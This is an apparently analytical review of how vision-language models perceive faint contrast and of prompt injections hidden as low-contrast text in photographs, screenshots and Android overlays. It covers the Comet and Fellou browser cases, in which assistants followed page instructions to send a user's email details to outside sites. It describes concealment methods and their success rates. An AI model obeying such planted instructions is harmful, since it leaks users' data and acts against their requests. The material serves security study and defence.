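The encoders' sensitivity curves differ from those of people. DINOv2 and SD-VAE respond most strongly to medium-width stripes, as people do, but SD-VAE loses far more sensitivity to wide stripes. OpenCLIP and SAM-2 respond erratically, with no clear peak. People's peak sensitivity shifts towards coarser detail for colour patterns, but the encoders' does not. All the models lose sensitivity faster than people do as the background darkens. Cai and colleagues suspect this is because the training pictures are mostly well exposed and contain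 little detail in the shadows. If complete models inherit this weakness, faint text on a dark page should be harder for them to read than text of the same luminance contrast on a white page.

The encoders did much better when the researchers laid a test pattern over another visible pattern. One DINOv2 model scored 0.98 for a patch on noise. The researchers point out that photographs contain many overlapping textures but few barely visible patterns on uniform backgrounds, so training on photographs gives encoders few examples of such faint patterns.

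A language model could still detect a pattern that produces only a small angle, because it receives each patch's vector separately. An encoder with 14-pixel patches divides these images into 256 patches. If a letter turned one patch's vector by 90 degrees and left the other 255 unchanged, and all the vectors had the same length, the difference for the whole image would be only 0.03. Cai and colleagues found a difference of exactly zero for some models at most points near the human threshold. If their software calculated the cosine in 32-bit numbers, any difference below about 0.0001 would have rounded to zero.

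### Asking the model

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues treated each model as an observer and counted its answers. Their images were 256 × 256 pixels, representing a visual field of four by four degrees, with a mean luminance of 40 cd/m². Each contained noise filtered to one spatial frequency, which looks like irregular blotches of similar size. The frequencies went up to 32 cycles per degree, where light and dark alternate from one pixel to the next. They used 160 evenly spaced contrast values from 0 to 0.8 at each frequency.

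The models answered a yes/no question about whether the image contained a pattern. The group wrote 25 versions of it: ten with different nouns for "pattern", ten with an adjective such as "visible" or "noticeable", and five with a different word order. For each version, frequency and contrast, a model saw ten images with different noise. The researchers then fitted the share of yes answers with a Weibull curve, a standard S-shaped curve in vision research:

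P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

Here c is the contrast, α moves the curve along the contrast axis, and β sets how steep it is. The threshold is the contrast at which P is 50%, which equals α × (ln 2)^(1/β). With α = 0.10 and β = 2, for example, the threshold is 0.083 and the sensitivity is 12. Averaging the sensitivities over the 25 wordings gave one curve per model.

The researchers compared these curves with the Standard Spatial Observer, a published model of human contrast sensitivity. Correlation measures whether two curves have the same shape. Root mean square error, the square root of the average squared gap between the curves, also depends on their height. All eight models in the results are small open models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters.

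| Model | Correlation with human curve | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| Magma-8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.69 | 125.2 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

The two models whose curves are shaped most like the human curve also have the largest errors. A model with no sensitivity would have an error equal to the root mean square of the human curve. Four models with quite different curves have errors between 130.6 and 131.6, which suggests that their errors are close to that value and their sensitivity is tiny compared with a person's. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's correlation of 0.86 therefore probably means that its curve rises and falls where the human curve does but stays close to zero.

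Models fall short of people mainly at low spatial frequencies. At high frequencies, where human sensitivity drops, some models did better than people. Fine detail distinguishes small letters, so a model could be worse than a person at seeing broad, faint blotches and still better at reading small, faint text. The comparison depends on viewing distance, though. Both studies assumed about 60 pixels per degree, and a user who leans closer becomes more sensitive to finer patterns on the screen.

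The models' answers varied a good deal with the wording of the question. The InternVL2.5 models were the least stable across the 25 versions, and LLaVA-1.5-7B was among the most stable. Some versions also differ in meaning because they ask about a "design", a "motif" or a "composition", and an observer who clearly sees random blotches could reasonably say no to all three. An average over such questions mixes what a model sees with how it interprets the words.

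The curves seem to capture something about vision. The researchers added noise to ordinary photographs one frequency at a time, or filtered that frequency out, keeping the total change in pixel values constant, and had InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B classify the results. Each model's accuracy fell most at the frequencies where its sensitivity peaked. A general habit of answering yes or no would not produce that match, although the paper shows it for only two models of one family.

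### Why models that fail these tests might still read faint text

Text one level below white has a Weber contrast of 0.9% in luminance, so a model that reads it needs a sensitivity of at least 110. Text twelve levels below white needs about 10. These figures can't be compared directly with sensitivities based on other contrast measures. *The Perceptual Cost of Passthrough* (2026), a study of headset displays, explains that researchers use Weber contrast for letters, Michelson contrast for gratings and root-mean-square contrast for natural images. Noise is also usually measured by root-mean-square contrast, which is the standard deviation of the luminance divided by its mean. If strokes cover 15% of a block of text, its root-mean-square contrast is only about 36% of its Weber contrast. Reading one-level text would then require a sensitivity of about 300 instead of 110.

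The test's range of contrasts doesn't explain the models' low sensitivity. The test used 160 contrast values from 0 to 0.8, so its faintest pattern had a contrast of 0.5%, and it couldn't distinguish sensitivities above about 200. A model with a sensitivity of 300 would still have scored at the top of the scale, and these models scored far below that.

Rounding pixel values to whole levels may have added to the problem. If the researchers used 8-bit images and the same 400 cd/m² display as Cai and colleagues, their grey background was level 89, where a change of one level gives a contrast of 2.3%. Noise with a contrast of 0.5% would then change only about 2% of the pixels, and noise with a contrast of 1% would change about a quarter of them, so rounding too affects only the faintest patterns.

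A more plausible explanation is that the models detect the pattern but don't report it. A yes/no question lets an observer say no when unsure, whereas the Pelli-Robson letter test makes patients guess. The Weibull curve above makes this problem worse because it always gives 0% at zero contrast, and so has no term for false alarms.

Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, used the standard correction from signal detection theory:

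d′ = z(rate of yes to patterns) − z(rate of yes to blanks)

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. If two models answer yes to half the patterned images at some contrast, they have the same threshold under the 50% rule. But if one answers yes to 2% of blank images and the other to 30%, their d′ values are 2.05 and 0.52. Reith and Wandell set their threshold at a d′ of 1.5, so by their standard the first model's threshold is below this contrast and the second model's is above it.

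*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this explanation. The researchers showed 20 models pairs of images and asked whether the two differed. In a pilot test with contrast changes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a difference in 89% of cases on average, but the 7B and 72B versions did so in only 6% and 8%. The paper lists the same vision encoder for all three, so the gap probably comes from the language component. In the main test, which required several consistent answers with matching explanations, the 3B version instead needed a larger contrast change than the other two.

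Other results from the same study support this. When the question named the kind of change to look for, thresholds fell by an average of 38% for blur and 68% for banding, the visible steps that appear in smooth gradients. Several small models gave invalid responses more than 80% of the time, often because the explanation was missing or incomplete, and these responses raised their thresholds. But reluctance can't be the full explanation. One large encoder's output changed barely more for a strong contrast change than for a mild one, although people could easily see the strong one.

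Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also tested the image-and-caption models CLIP and SigLIP 2. They compared each image with two captions, one describing a pattern and one a flat image, and took the closer caption as the answer instead of asking for a yes. Both models had higher and flatter sensitivity curves than the conversational models. Perhaps the encoder registers faint patterns that the full model fails to report. The method has its own bias, though. If the "pattern" caption is closer to grey images in general, the model will choose it even for a blank image, and its sensitivity will look high at every frequency.

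Vision-language models may be better suited to reading text than to detecting noise. They learn to transcribe text, while noise in most pictures is something to ignore. They can also transcribe a word correctly when a few strokes are missing, because the other letters limit what the word can be.

Reith and Wandell found that a network's contrast sensitivity depends on the kind of pattern it has to detect. They trained a convolutional network, an older type of image model, to detect patterns in simulated camera noise, and compared it with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the image. The network came within 3% of the ideal on regular stripes and within 6% on faces, but on irregular textures it was about two and a half times less sensitive. Its task was easy because the researchers retrained it for every pattern and contrast, using 300,000 examples each time.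 Even so, it detected contrasts well below 1%, so low sensitivity isn't built into this kind of model. The noise that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used was also irregular, and it differed from image to image, so there was no fixed shape to learn.

Models do not always detect faint letters easily. Chen and colleagues laid text watermarks over photographs at opacities from 1% to 50%. People detected them at about 2%, while the most sensitive model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, needed about 20%, and GPT-4o needed about 25%. People had an advantage because they reported when they saw the image flicker, which makes small changes conspicuous. The models also had to pick out the letters against the detail of a photograph and judge whether two images differed, rather than transcribe words on a plain background. Comparing this result with the one-level transcriptions suggests that the background and the question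 matter at least as much as whether the pattern consists of letters.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested only small models. In Chen and colleagues' contrast test, which used a scale of 50 levels of change, larger models did better but still needed bigger changes than people did. SmolVLM-256M needed level 46, Qwen2-VL-72B level 33 and GPT-4o level 15, while people needed only level 3.4.

*Hawkeye* (2026), a study of barely legible text, measured the smallest clean digital text that models can read. Every Qwen3-VL model read at least 90% of characters correctly down to a height of about 5 pixels, while GPT-5 needed 6.3. At 4 pixels, a 4-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose got 48% of characters right and GPT-6 Astra got 27%. In photographs and other natural scenes, accuracy began to fall at about 20 pixels. These tests measured the effect of letter size, not contrast, but they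 show that small open models can read fine text very well on clean images. Model size alone therefore doesn't explain the weak results on noise.

Reluctance and the choice of noise are the best-supported of these explanations, and they could easily act together. None of the studies tested the same model on both letters and noise at the same contrast, with blank images to count false alarms, so how much each contributes is unknown.

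Nobody appears to have repeated either sensitivity test on models released in 2026. The closest work, *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026), used photographs with plainly visible contrast. The researchers processed ten scenes in seven ways and asked six newer models which of two versions had the higher contrast. The models had to pick one, so they could not hold back an answer. The researchers compared each model's ranking of the seven methods with that of 20 people. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, agreed best, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.79 and GPT-5.2 at 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 reached 0.54, and InternVL3.5-38B only 0.14. With only seven methods to rank, just the top two correlations were statistically significant. Claude's answers were the most consistent, varying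 across three runs for only 1.9% of pairs, so a model can judge contrast consistently without judging it as people do.

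## Near-white text hidden in ordinary images

Still images are simpler to test than a working agent because the model gives one answer to one picture, with no clicks to follow. Two studies hid faint instructions in photographs. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could transcribe text five levels from its background. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) measured how often text eight levels from its background changed a model's answer.

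### Level 250 on white and level 5 on black

Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 photographs and asked a question about each: what the object was, what colour it was, how many there were, or which was largest. They printed a short instruction on each photograph for the model to answer with one fixed word instead. They tested twelve open vision-language models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Ovis and Qwen families, with 7 to 78 billion parameters. They also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a smaller set.

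To test legibility, the researchers told the models to output the instruction in the image and counted only exact copies. They made the text faint in three ways: 25% opacity, level 5 on a black background, and level 250 on a white background. Most models still transcribed the text at high rates, especially on the black and white backgrounds. The paper shows these rates only in a chart and doesn't state the numbers.

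The three conditions differ widely in contrast. Text at level 250 on white has a luminance contrast of 4.4%. Text at level 5 on black has a contrast of about 30% in a dim room and 3% in a brighter one. Black text at 25% opacity on white would be 64 levels below its background, a contrast of 48%. The text at 25% opacity was still the hardest for the models to read, presumably because it lay over a detailed photograph rather than an even background.

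The researchers call all three kinds of text nearly imperceptible to humans, but they did not test any people. A contrast of 48% is easy to see on a plain page. The claim is more plausible for the near-white text. If the researchers kept their default size of 20 points, its capitals were at most about 19 pixels tall. By the square-root rule, a practised observer would need capitals about 25 pixels tall at the near-white text's contrast.

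The models were also told that there was an instruction to find, an advantage they would lack in a real attack. The test therefore doesn't show whether they would notice the instruction unprompted.

Cheng and colleagues measured changed answers separately from transcription, and the only faint text they tested this way was at 25% opacity. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the planted word in 90% of cases when the text was opaque and in 49% at 25% opacity. LLaVA-v1.6-72B fell from 69% to 25%. The paper reports no such rates for near-white text, so the high transcription rates for that text don't show that it would have changed the models' answers.

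The study also covered image generators, which redraw a picture according to a text request. Four of them use a CLIP encoder to turn the source picture into vectors, and faint text in the source changed what they drew. The researchers scored how closely each new picture matched the planted word. Text at 25% opacity produced 41% to 90% of the score increase that opaque text did, depending on the generator (calculated from the published averages). A generator can be affected without transcribing the word, so the result is closer to evidence that the text changed the picture's representation than that the generator read it. For near-white and near-black text, the paper has only example pictures, in which the text still changed the output of two commercial generators, GPT-4 and Dreamina.

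### A limit of eight levels

Zhu set a limit on how far any pixel could move from its original value:

largest |new value − old value|, over all pixels and all three channels ≤ 8 levels

Researchers call this an ℓ∞ limit and write it as 8/255. A pixel's red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128, and every pixel in the image can change by that much at once.

Zhu's program finds the most evenly coloured parts of a photograph and places the letters there, shifting every pixel in them by the full 8 levels. On an even surface, neighbouring pixels differ only at the edge of a stroke. On an animal's fur, neighbouring pixels can already differ by much more than 8 levels. If those differences have a standard deviation of 20 levels, the shift is only 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 4 on a wall where the standard deviation is 2. Averaging over more pixels helps, but if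 the variation were random, a stroke on the fur would need a hundred times as many pixels to stand out as well as one on the wall.

The main experiment used 500 photographs of cats and dogs, resized to 672 × 672 pixels. LLaVA-NeXT-72B had to pick the animal's breed from four options, while hidden text instructed it to name a specific wrong breed. Without hidden text, the model was right 91.0% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, it would have named the target breed by accident about 3% of the time.

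| Largest allowed change | Text appears once | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 26.6% | 35.2% | 37.6% |
| 16 levels | 48.6% | 65.4% | 64.2% |
| 32 levels | 69.4% | 76.6% | 76.4% |

The table gives the share of pictures for which the model named the planted breed. With a limit of 8 levels, the highest share was 37.6%, and the model's overall error rate rose from 9.0% to 41.2%. Doubling the limit to 16 levels raised that share more than any amount of repetition at 8.

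Repeating the text four times helped at every limit, but eight copies did about as well as four. Zhu suggests that too many copies may interfere with each other. The evidence for that is weak, since the drop was only 6 pictures out of 500 at 16 levels and one at 32 levels.

Font size mattered as much as contrast. With eight copies at the 8-level limit, success was 7.4% at size 10, 37.6% at size 30 and 23.6% at size 50. The largest letters did worse than mid-sized ones because they need a larger even area, which many photographs lack. At 32 levels this drop almost vanished, but size 10 still reached only 25.0%, so the smallest letters probably failed because of their size, not their contrast. Every figure in the table is the best of five font sizes, chosen on the same 500 pictures, so an attacker who had to choose one size in advance would do slightly worse.

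Zhu didn't ask the model to transcribe the text under these limits, so when the model answered correctly, it's unclear whether it missed the text, misread it, or read it and carried on with its task.

### Larger models obey more often

Both papers found mainly that larger models are more likely to obey hidden text, not that they are better at reading it.

In a preliminary test, Zhu printed plainly visible text on a photograph of a tiger. All the models could report the text, including the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma. Only LLaVA-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and the GPT-4 models followed a simple instruction in the text, and only the GPT-4 models followed a harder one, to describe a different animal. The test used a single photograph, so the results are a rough guide.

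Cheng and colleagues found the same split on a much larger set. Their smaller models transcribed the instructions well but rarely followed them.

| Model | Gave the planted word, 25% opacity | Gave the planted word, opaque text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-72B | 24.7% | 68.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 5.1% | 25.1% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.5% | 1.5% |
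| Ovis2-8B | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| Ovis2-16B | 18.4% | 39.0% |
| Ovis2-34B | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.0% | 90.3% |

Model size only partly explains how often a model followed the hidden text. In the InternVL and Ovis families, the middle-sized model followed it most often, and the largest InternVL model almost never did. Differences in training presumably explain much of this, though neither paper tested that. The scoring also favours models that give short answers, because an answer counted only if it matched the planted word exactly.

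A user instruction to ignore text in the image also lowered the rate for opaque text, from 90% to 42% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 60% to 12% for GPT-4o, but only from 67% to 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The images were the same in both cases, so the instruction changed whether the models acted on the text.

### Why the largest pixel change is a poor measure of visibility

The ℓ∞ limit comes from research on adversarial images, where the changes usually look like noise. It is easy to compute and gives researchers a common rule for comparing attacks. But it depends only on the largest change to any pixel value and ignores how the changed pixels are arranged.

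Two attackers could each change pixels in an even mid-grey area by the full limit of 8 levels. One raises or lowers every pixel at random, while the other raises only the pixels that form letters, with strokes 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. The eye partly averages neighbouring pixels. Over an area the size of one stroke (60 pixels), the random changes mostly cancel, so their average typically differs from the grey by about 1 level (8/√60), while the stroke differs by the full 8. Much of the noise is also too fine for people to see well, whereas most of the letters' difference is in coarser patterns. A viewer would see the noise as a slight grain but would be able to make out the letters faintly.

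A third attacker could brighten the area and everything around it by 8 levels. This would change every pixel by the maximum amount, but a viewer who had never seen the original would see nothing unusual.

The limit is also the same for all backgrounds and colours, although a shift of 8 levels makes about twice as much luminance contrast on mid-grey as on white, and about ten times as much in the green channel as in the blue. Viewing distance also affects what people see. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), a study of overlapping layers of text, cites a 2006 experiment with images that combined a coarse picture and a fine one. People saw one or the other depending on how far away they were.

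Zhu compared text with pixel changes that spelled no words, optimised on a smaller model or on the image encoder alone. At the 8-level limit, these pixel changes made LLaVA-NeXT-72B name the chosen breed in at most 7.8% of cases, against 37.6% for text. Both attacks had the same limit, but the letters were probably easier for a person to see, so the comparison doesn't show which attack would work better if both were equally visible.

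Zhu did not test human observers either. The paper describes the text in one example photograph as "really hard to notice", but this is the author's own judgement. It may well be right, since viewers will be looking at the dog in the picture. However, someone told where to look could probably read some of Zhu's most effective text. If the font sizes are in pixels, as is usual in drawing software, capitals at size 30 are about 21 pixels tall. Under the square-root rule, the smallest letter a practised observer can recognise is about 20 pixels tall for text 8 levels below white, and about 15 for text 8 levels above mid-grey.

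Later work has tended to repeat the assumption. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) classifies attacks on AI tools for digital investigators. A table in the paper lists low-contrast text in images as hidden from the human examiner and visible to the model, but gives no contrast value.

### Measurements published in 2026

Newer models have replaced all those in the 2025 experiments. Two papers from 2026 measured related effects, but they too used older models.

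Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, hid instructions in everyday photographs and gave them to GPT-4-turbo with no other input. Bright purple text made the model output a set phrase in 73% to 100% of attempts, depending on the wording. The researchers then drew the text in the average colour of an even region and shifted its brightness. With a shift of 20 levels, the attack worked in 41% of attempts, or 64% when the wording also named the objects to ignore. With that longer wording, it worked in 52% of attempts at a shift of 15 levels and in 18% with no shift. Text with no shift can still contrast with its background, because letters in one flat colour can stand out from a surface that varies even slightly.

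Success was much lower when the letters followed the background more closely. Matching each letter's colour to the patch behind it gave a success rate of at most 19% when the text fitted in one region, and shifting each pixel separately gave at most 10%. The per-pixel method closely resembles Zhu's, which reached 65% at 16 levels. The two experiments differed in model, pictures, wording and task, so the gap has no single obvious cause. Nagaraja and colleagues describe the text as nearly invisible to people but didn't test this with viewers. They considered mean squared error as a measure of distortion, but like the ℓ∞ limit, it ignores how the pixels are arranged.

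Ide, Yamada and colleagues came closer to measuring a threshold in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026). They tested how accurately four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters read single words at different contrasts. Accuracy rose steeply over a narrow range of contrast, and where that range fell depended on the model and the font size. A similarly steep rise would help explain why Zhu's success rate nearly doubled between 8 and 16 levels.

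In a separate test, the same group rendered a question and a passage in one of six greys on white and put one misleading word in black. The faintest grey was level 240, whose 13% contrast makes it much easier to see than the near-white text of Cheng and colleagues. As the passage faded from nearly black to this grey, the share of IDEFICS2-8B's answers that contained the misleading word rose from 24% to 36%. But that model seldom answered correctly at any contrast. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the only one of the four models tested that answered most questions well, the share rose only from 4% to 6%.

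## Faint text in a screenshot taken by the Comet browser

In the photograph experiments, hidden text could only change a model's answers. On 21 October 2025, the browser company Brave published a case in which faint text in an image led Comet, a commercial browser from the AI search company Perplexity, to act on a user's account. Trail of Bits, a security firm that Perplexity hired, reports in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) that an assistant in Comet's sidebar can read the current page, search the browsing history and operate the browser for the user. Comet therefore doesn't rely only on screenshots, but it lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it, and Brave's attack used that feature.

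### The demonstration and the timeline

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, describe an attack in which a web page contains an image with instructions written in faint light-blue letters on yellow. The user takes a screenshot of the page and asks the assistant about it. Comet extracts the words from the image and passes them to the language model without distinguishing them from the user's question. The model treats the words as commands and uses the browser's tools to carry them out.

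The software developer Simon Willison describes the demonstration in a blog note also called *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. The page showed a picture of a yellow wall with shuttered windows, and the user asked who the author was. The hidden text contained instructions to look up the user's email address in the account settings and send it to an outside website, and the assistant followed them. Those instructions appeared only in the hidden text, so some part of Comet must have transcribed it well enough to act on it.

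Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, found the flaw on 1 October 2025, and Brave reported it to Perplexity the same day. Brave gave notice on 2 October that it would publish the flaw, and did so on 21 October. The published timeline lists no reply from Perplexity, no fix and no retest. Willison couldn't tell from Brave's post whether Perplexity had fixed the problem, and *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib's later summary of Brave's disclosures, doesn't mention a fix either. Perplexity may still have replied or changed the feature without Brave recording it.

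Brave gives a much fuller timeline for an earlier flaw in Comet. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib reported that Comet had obeyed instructions in a Reddit comment when a user asked it to summarize the page. Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025, and two days later Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix. A retest on 28 July showed that the fix was incomplete. Another on 13 August suggested that the flaw had been fixed, but after publishing its findings on 20 August, Brave found that Comet was still partly vulnerable.

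### Contrast and success rate

Brave published no colour values for the screenshot attack, so nobody can calculate the contrast, and "light blue" on "yellow" could describe a wide range of contrasts. In the standard list of web colours, light blue has red, green and blue levels of 173, 216 and 230. It is darker than pure yellow (255, 255, 0), with a luminance contrast of 31%, but lighter than a duller yellow (220, 190, 100), with a contrast of 20%. Some yellow between these two must have the same luminance as the blue, so text on it would differ from the background only in tint. Brave's text was presumably closer to its background than in any of these examples, because large letters in such different colours would be easy to notice.

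Light blue and yellow suit concealment because they differ most in the blue channel, which people see mainly as tint. The text may therefore have been harder to read than grey text with an equally large difference in levels. The contrast of the letters is also uncertain, because it would vary with the colour of the pictured wall, which usually differs from place to place.

Chaikin and Sahib call the text "unseeable" in their title, nearly invisible when they introduce the attack, and imperceptible when they describe how Comet extracted it. They don't report testing the text on people, and their descriptions don't distinguish between text people can't see and text they can see but don't notice.

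The success rate is also unknown. Brave showed the attack working but didn't report how many attempts it made. Even if the first attempt worked, the attack could still fail most of the time. Small changes in wording can determine whether an attack works. In one Trail of Bits test, a fake system warning with accidental spelling mistakes fooled Comet, but when the testers corrected the mistakes, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent.

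A single successful demonstration does not establish how often an attack works, and success rates in later measurements vary widely. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Perplexity and university researchers, tested seven AI agents against prompt injections found mostly on live websites. The original injections worked on between 0.5% and 4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. When other models revised each failed injection using feedback from the agent's behaviour, injections succeeded on between 31% and 95% of tasks within 64 attempts.

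### Which component read the words

Chaikin and Sahib suggest that Comet may have used optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictures of letters into text. They couldn't confirm this because Comet's source code isn't public. A vision-language model may instead have read the words directly from the image.

If Comet used OCR, it converted the hidden instruction to ordinary text before passing it to the language model. Chaikin and Sahib say that the attack bypassed text-based filtering. Perplexity could then close that gap fairly simply by running the extracted text through the filters it already uses for page text. It could also label the text as web content or set the OCR software to discard very faint words.

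If the model read the pixels itself, there was no text for a filter to check. Developers would have to inspect or alter the image, train the model to ignore instructions in pictures, or restrict what the assistant can do afterwards. They could run OCR just as a check, but it would miss any words that only the model can read. Comet might also send the model both the image and the extracted text, and filtering the text would then leave the words in the image.

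Outside researchers could investigate this by finding the faintest text that Comet transcribes and comparing it with the faintest text that common OCR programs and vision-language models can read. A match would be suggestive but not conclusive, because two systems can have similar limits.

Checks for prompt injections can be much weaker on images than on text. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues asked models to detect injections in different versions of the same web pages. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of attacks a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

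| Detector | Best F1 on page text | F1 on screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.2 | 78.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.4 | 37.5 |

A small detector that the team trained on screenshots scored 93.3 and raised false alarms on 6.1% of clean pages. But the researchers had used another model to check that each injection appeared in its screenshot, and they moved or removed those that failed. This probably excluded text too faint for that model to read, so the score is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch text like Brave's.

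### Fellou and instructions in plain sight

In the same post, Brave disclosed a flaw in Fellou, another browser with an AI assistant. Brave had reported the flaw on 20 August 2025, two months before publication. The timeline lists no reply or fix for Fellou either.

The attack on the Fellou browser used plainly visible text instead of faint text. When a user asked the assistant to go to a web page, the browser sent the page's visible text to the language model along with the request, even though the user hadn't asked for a summary. Instructions on the page could then override the user's request. In the demonstration Willison describes, the assistant opened the user's Gmail account to read the title of a recent email and send it to an outside site.

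Willison also describes the on-screen log, in which the assistant noted that the page contained instructions, listed the steps they called for, and began to carry them out. It had correctly identified where the instructions came from but still followed them as if the user had given them.

Chaikin and Sahib write that Fellou "demonstrated some resistance to hidden instruction attacks", but they don't describe those tests or give a success rate. The browser may have dropped hidden text before it reached the model, in which case the same instruction would probably have worked if it had been visible. Or the model may have received the text and ignored it, which would suggest that it was less likely to follow hidden instructions than visible ones.

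### Concealment and misplaced trust

The Comet attack depended on two separate failures. The user couldn't easily see the instructions and so had little chance to stop the assistant, and the system treated words on a web page as part of the user's request. Fellou followed visible instructions, so the second failure can cause harm without the first.

| Case | Could the user see the instructions? | Did the assistant obey? |
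|---|---|---|
| Comet, Reddit comment | Only after revealing text marked as a spoiler | Yes |
| Comet, screenshot | Barely, if at all | Yes |
| Fellou, hidden instructions | No | Fellou showed some resistance |
| Fellou, visible instructions | Yes | Yes |

Making all the text visible would give the user only a limited chance to intervene. The Comet user had the page open before taking the screenshot and could have read it first. The Fellou user asked for a page, and the assistant began acting on it as soon as it loaded. Either user would also have had to read the whole page and recognise the danger.

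If a browser didn't treat page content as the user's commands, it would protect users even from instructions they couldn't see. This is hard to achieve because a language model receives the user's request and the page content together. The security company Zenity uses the term "intent collision" for an agent merging a harmless request and an attacker's instructions into one plan, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* (2026). Chaikin and Sahib blame the way browsers assemble the model's input and recommend keeping the user's words separate from page content. In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier argues that the problem is more fundamental because current language models cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data.

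The evidence suggests that labels help only if the model acts on them. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also recognised the injection as an attack in the separate detection test. The models differed considerably, with Claude Sonnet 5 both recognising and following the injection on 19.7% of pages and GPT-5.5 on 2.0%. Schneier's claim therefore seems too strong as a description of how models behave, but revised attacks have succeeded, which supports his view that there is no reliable way to block them all.

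Limiting the assistant's actions can help even if the model is fooled. The assistant didn't need the user's account settings to answer a question about a picture's author, so Comet could have blocked access to them, whether OCR or the model had read the faint text. Chaikin and Sahib recommend asking the user to confirm sensitive actions, but this would have stopped the screenshot attack only if Comet counted opening the settings page or sending data to an outside site as sensitive. In 2026 Perplexity fixed a different flaw in Comet by blocking the assistant from opening files on the user's computer, whatever its instructions, according to TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked*. That limit wouldn't have stopped the screenshot attack, which used only web pages.

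Restricting an assistant's actions also doesn't protect its answers. In the tests with revised injections, attackers got GPT-5.5 to give a manipulated answer in 81% of the tasks with that goal, but to make an unauthorised change in only 29% of the tasks that required one. Faint text could lead an assistant that can't reach the user's account to name the wrong author.

### Brave's interest and independent evidence

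Brave competes with both Perplexity and Fellou, so it had a commercial reason to publicise their weaknesses. When it disclosed the Reddit flaw, it was developing its assistant, Leo, to browse the web for users, and it had examined Comet to compare the two. In its October post, Brave said it planned to offer such features to its more than 100 million users.

Trail of Bits, working for Perplexity, also found in April 2025 that Comet followed instructions on web pages and could be made to leak a user's emails. Perplexity's security lead said the audit had helped the company close those gaps before Comet's launch, but Brave found the Reddit flaw in July 2025. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that in August 2026 Zenity showed attackers could still manipulate several AI browsers, including Comet, through calendar invitations, emails and social media posts.

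None of that work tested faint text in screenshots. Nobody outside Brave appears to have published a replication of the light-blue-on-yellow attack, so Brave is still the only source of evidence that Comet followed instructions its user could hardly see.

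## Android overlay text at 2% opacity

Brave showed that faint text could steer a commercial assistant but published neither the contrast nor a success rate. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported how often models read text at specific opacities. Six vision-language models each read a sentence drawn over a phone's screen at 2% opacity in at least 18 of 20 trials. The sentence contained no instruction, so these counts measure only transcription. The researchers call such text invisible to people but didn't test this.

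### The malicious app and the five agents

The attack starts after the user has installed a malicious app on an Android phone. The app has permission to draw over other apps, as chat bubbles and screen dimmers do, and covers the display with a transparent layer of faint text. The user can still see and use what is underneath. Android merges the layer with the rest of the screen before it takes a screenshot, so the agent receives the text too. The attacker does not control the operating system, the agent or its model.

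Zhang and colleagues studied five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Each runs on a computer and controls the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, which requires the user to turn on a developer setting that most phone owners never touch. In January 2026, the projects had a combined total of more than 37,000 stars, a sign of popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The first three agents use only screenshots. Open-AutoGLM and MobA also receive Android's structured list of interface elements, but the researchers don't report that this helped either agent reject the faint text.

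They left out assistants built into phones, such as Samsung's Bixby, and all iPhones, where ordinary apps can't draw over one another.

### Reading one sentence

For the reading test, the app drew one neutral six-word sentence at five opacities. The researchers ran 20 trials for each model at each opacity and counted a trial as a success if the model extracted the sentence.

| Opacity | Largest possible difference from background | GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4V | Qwen3-VL-Plus | AutoGLM-Phone |
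|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 levels | 20 of 20 each | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
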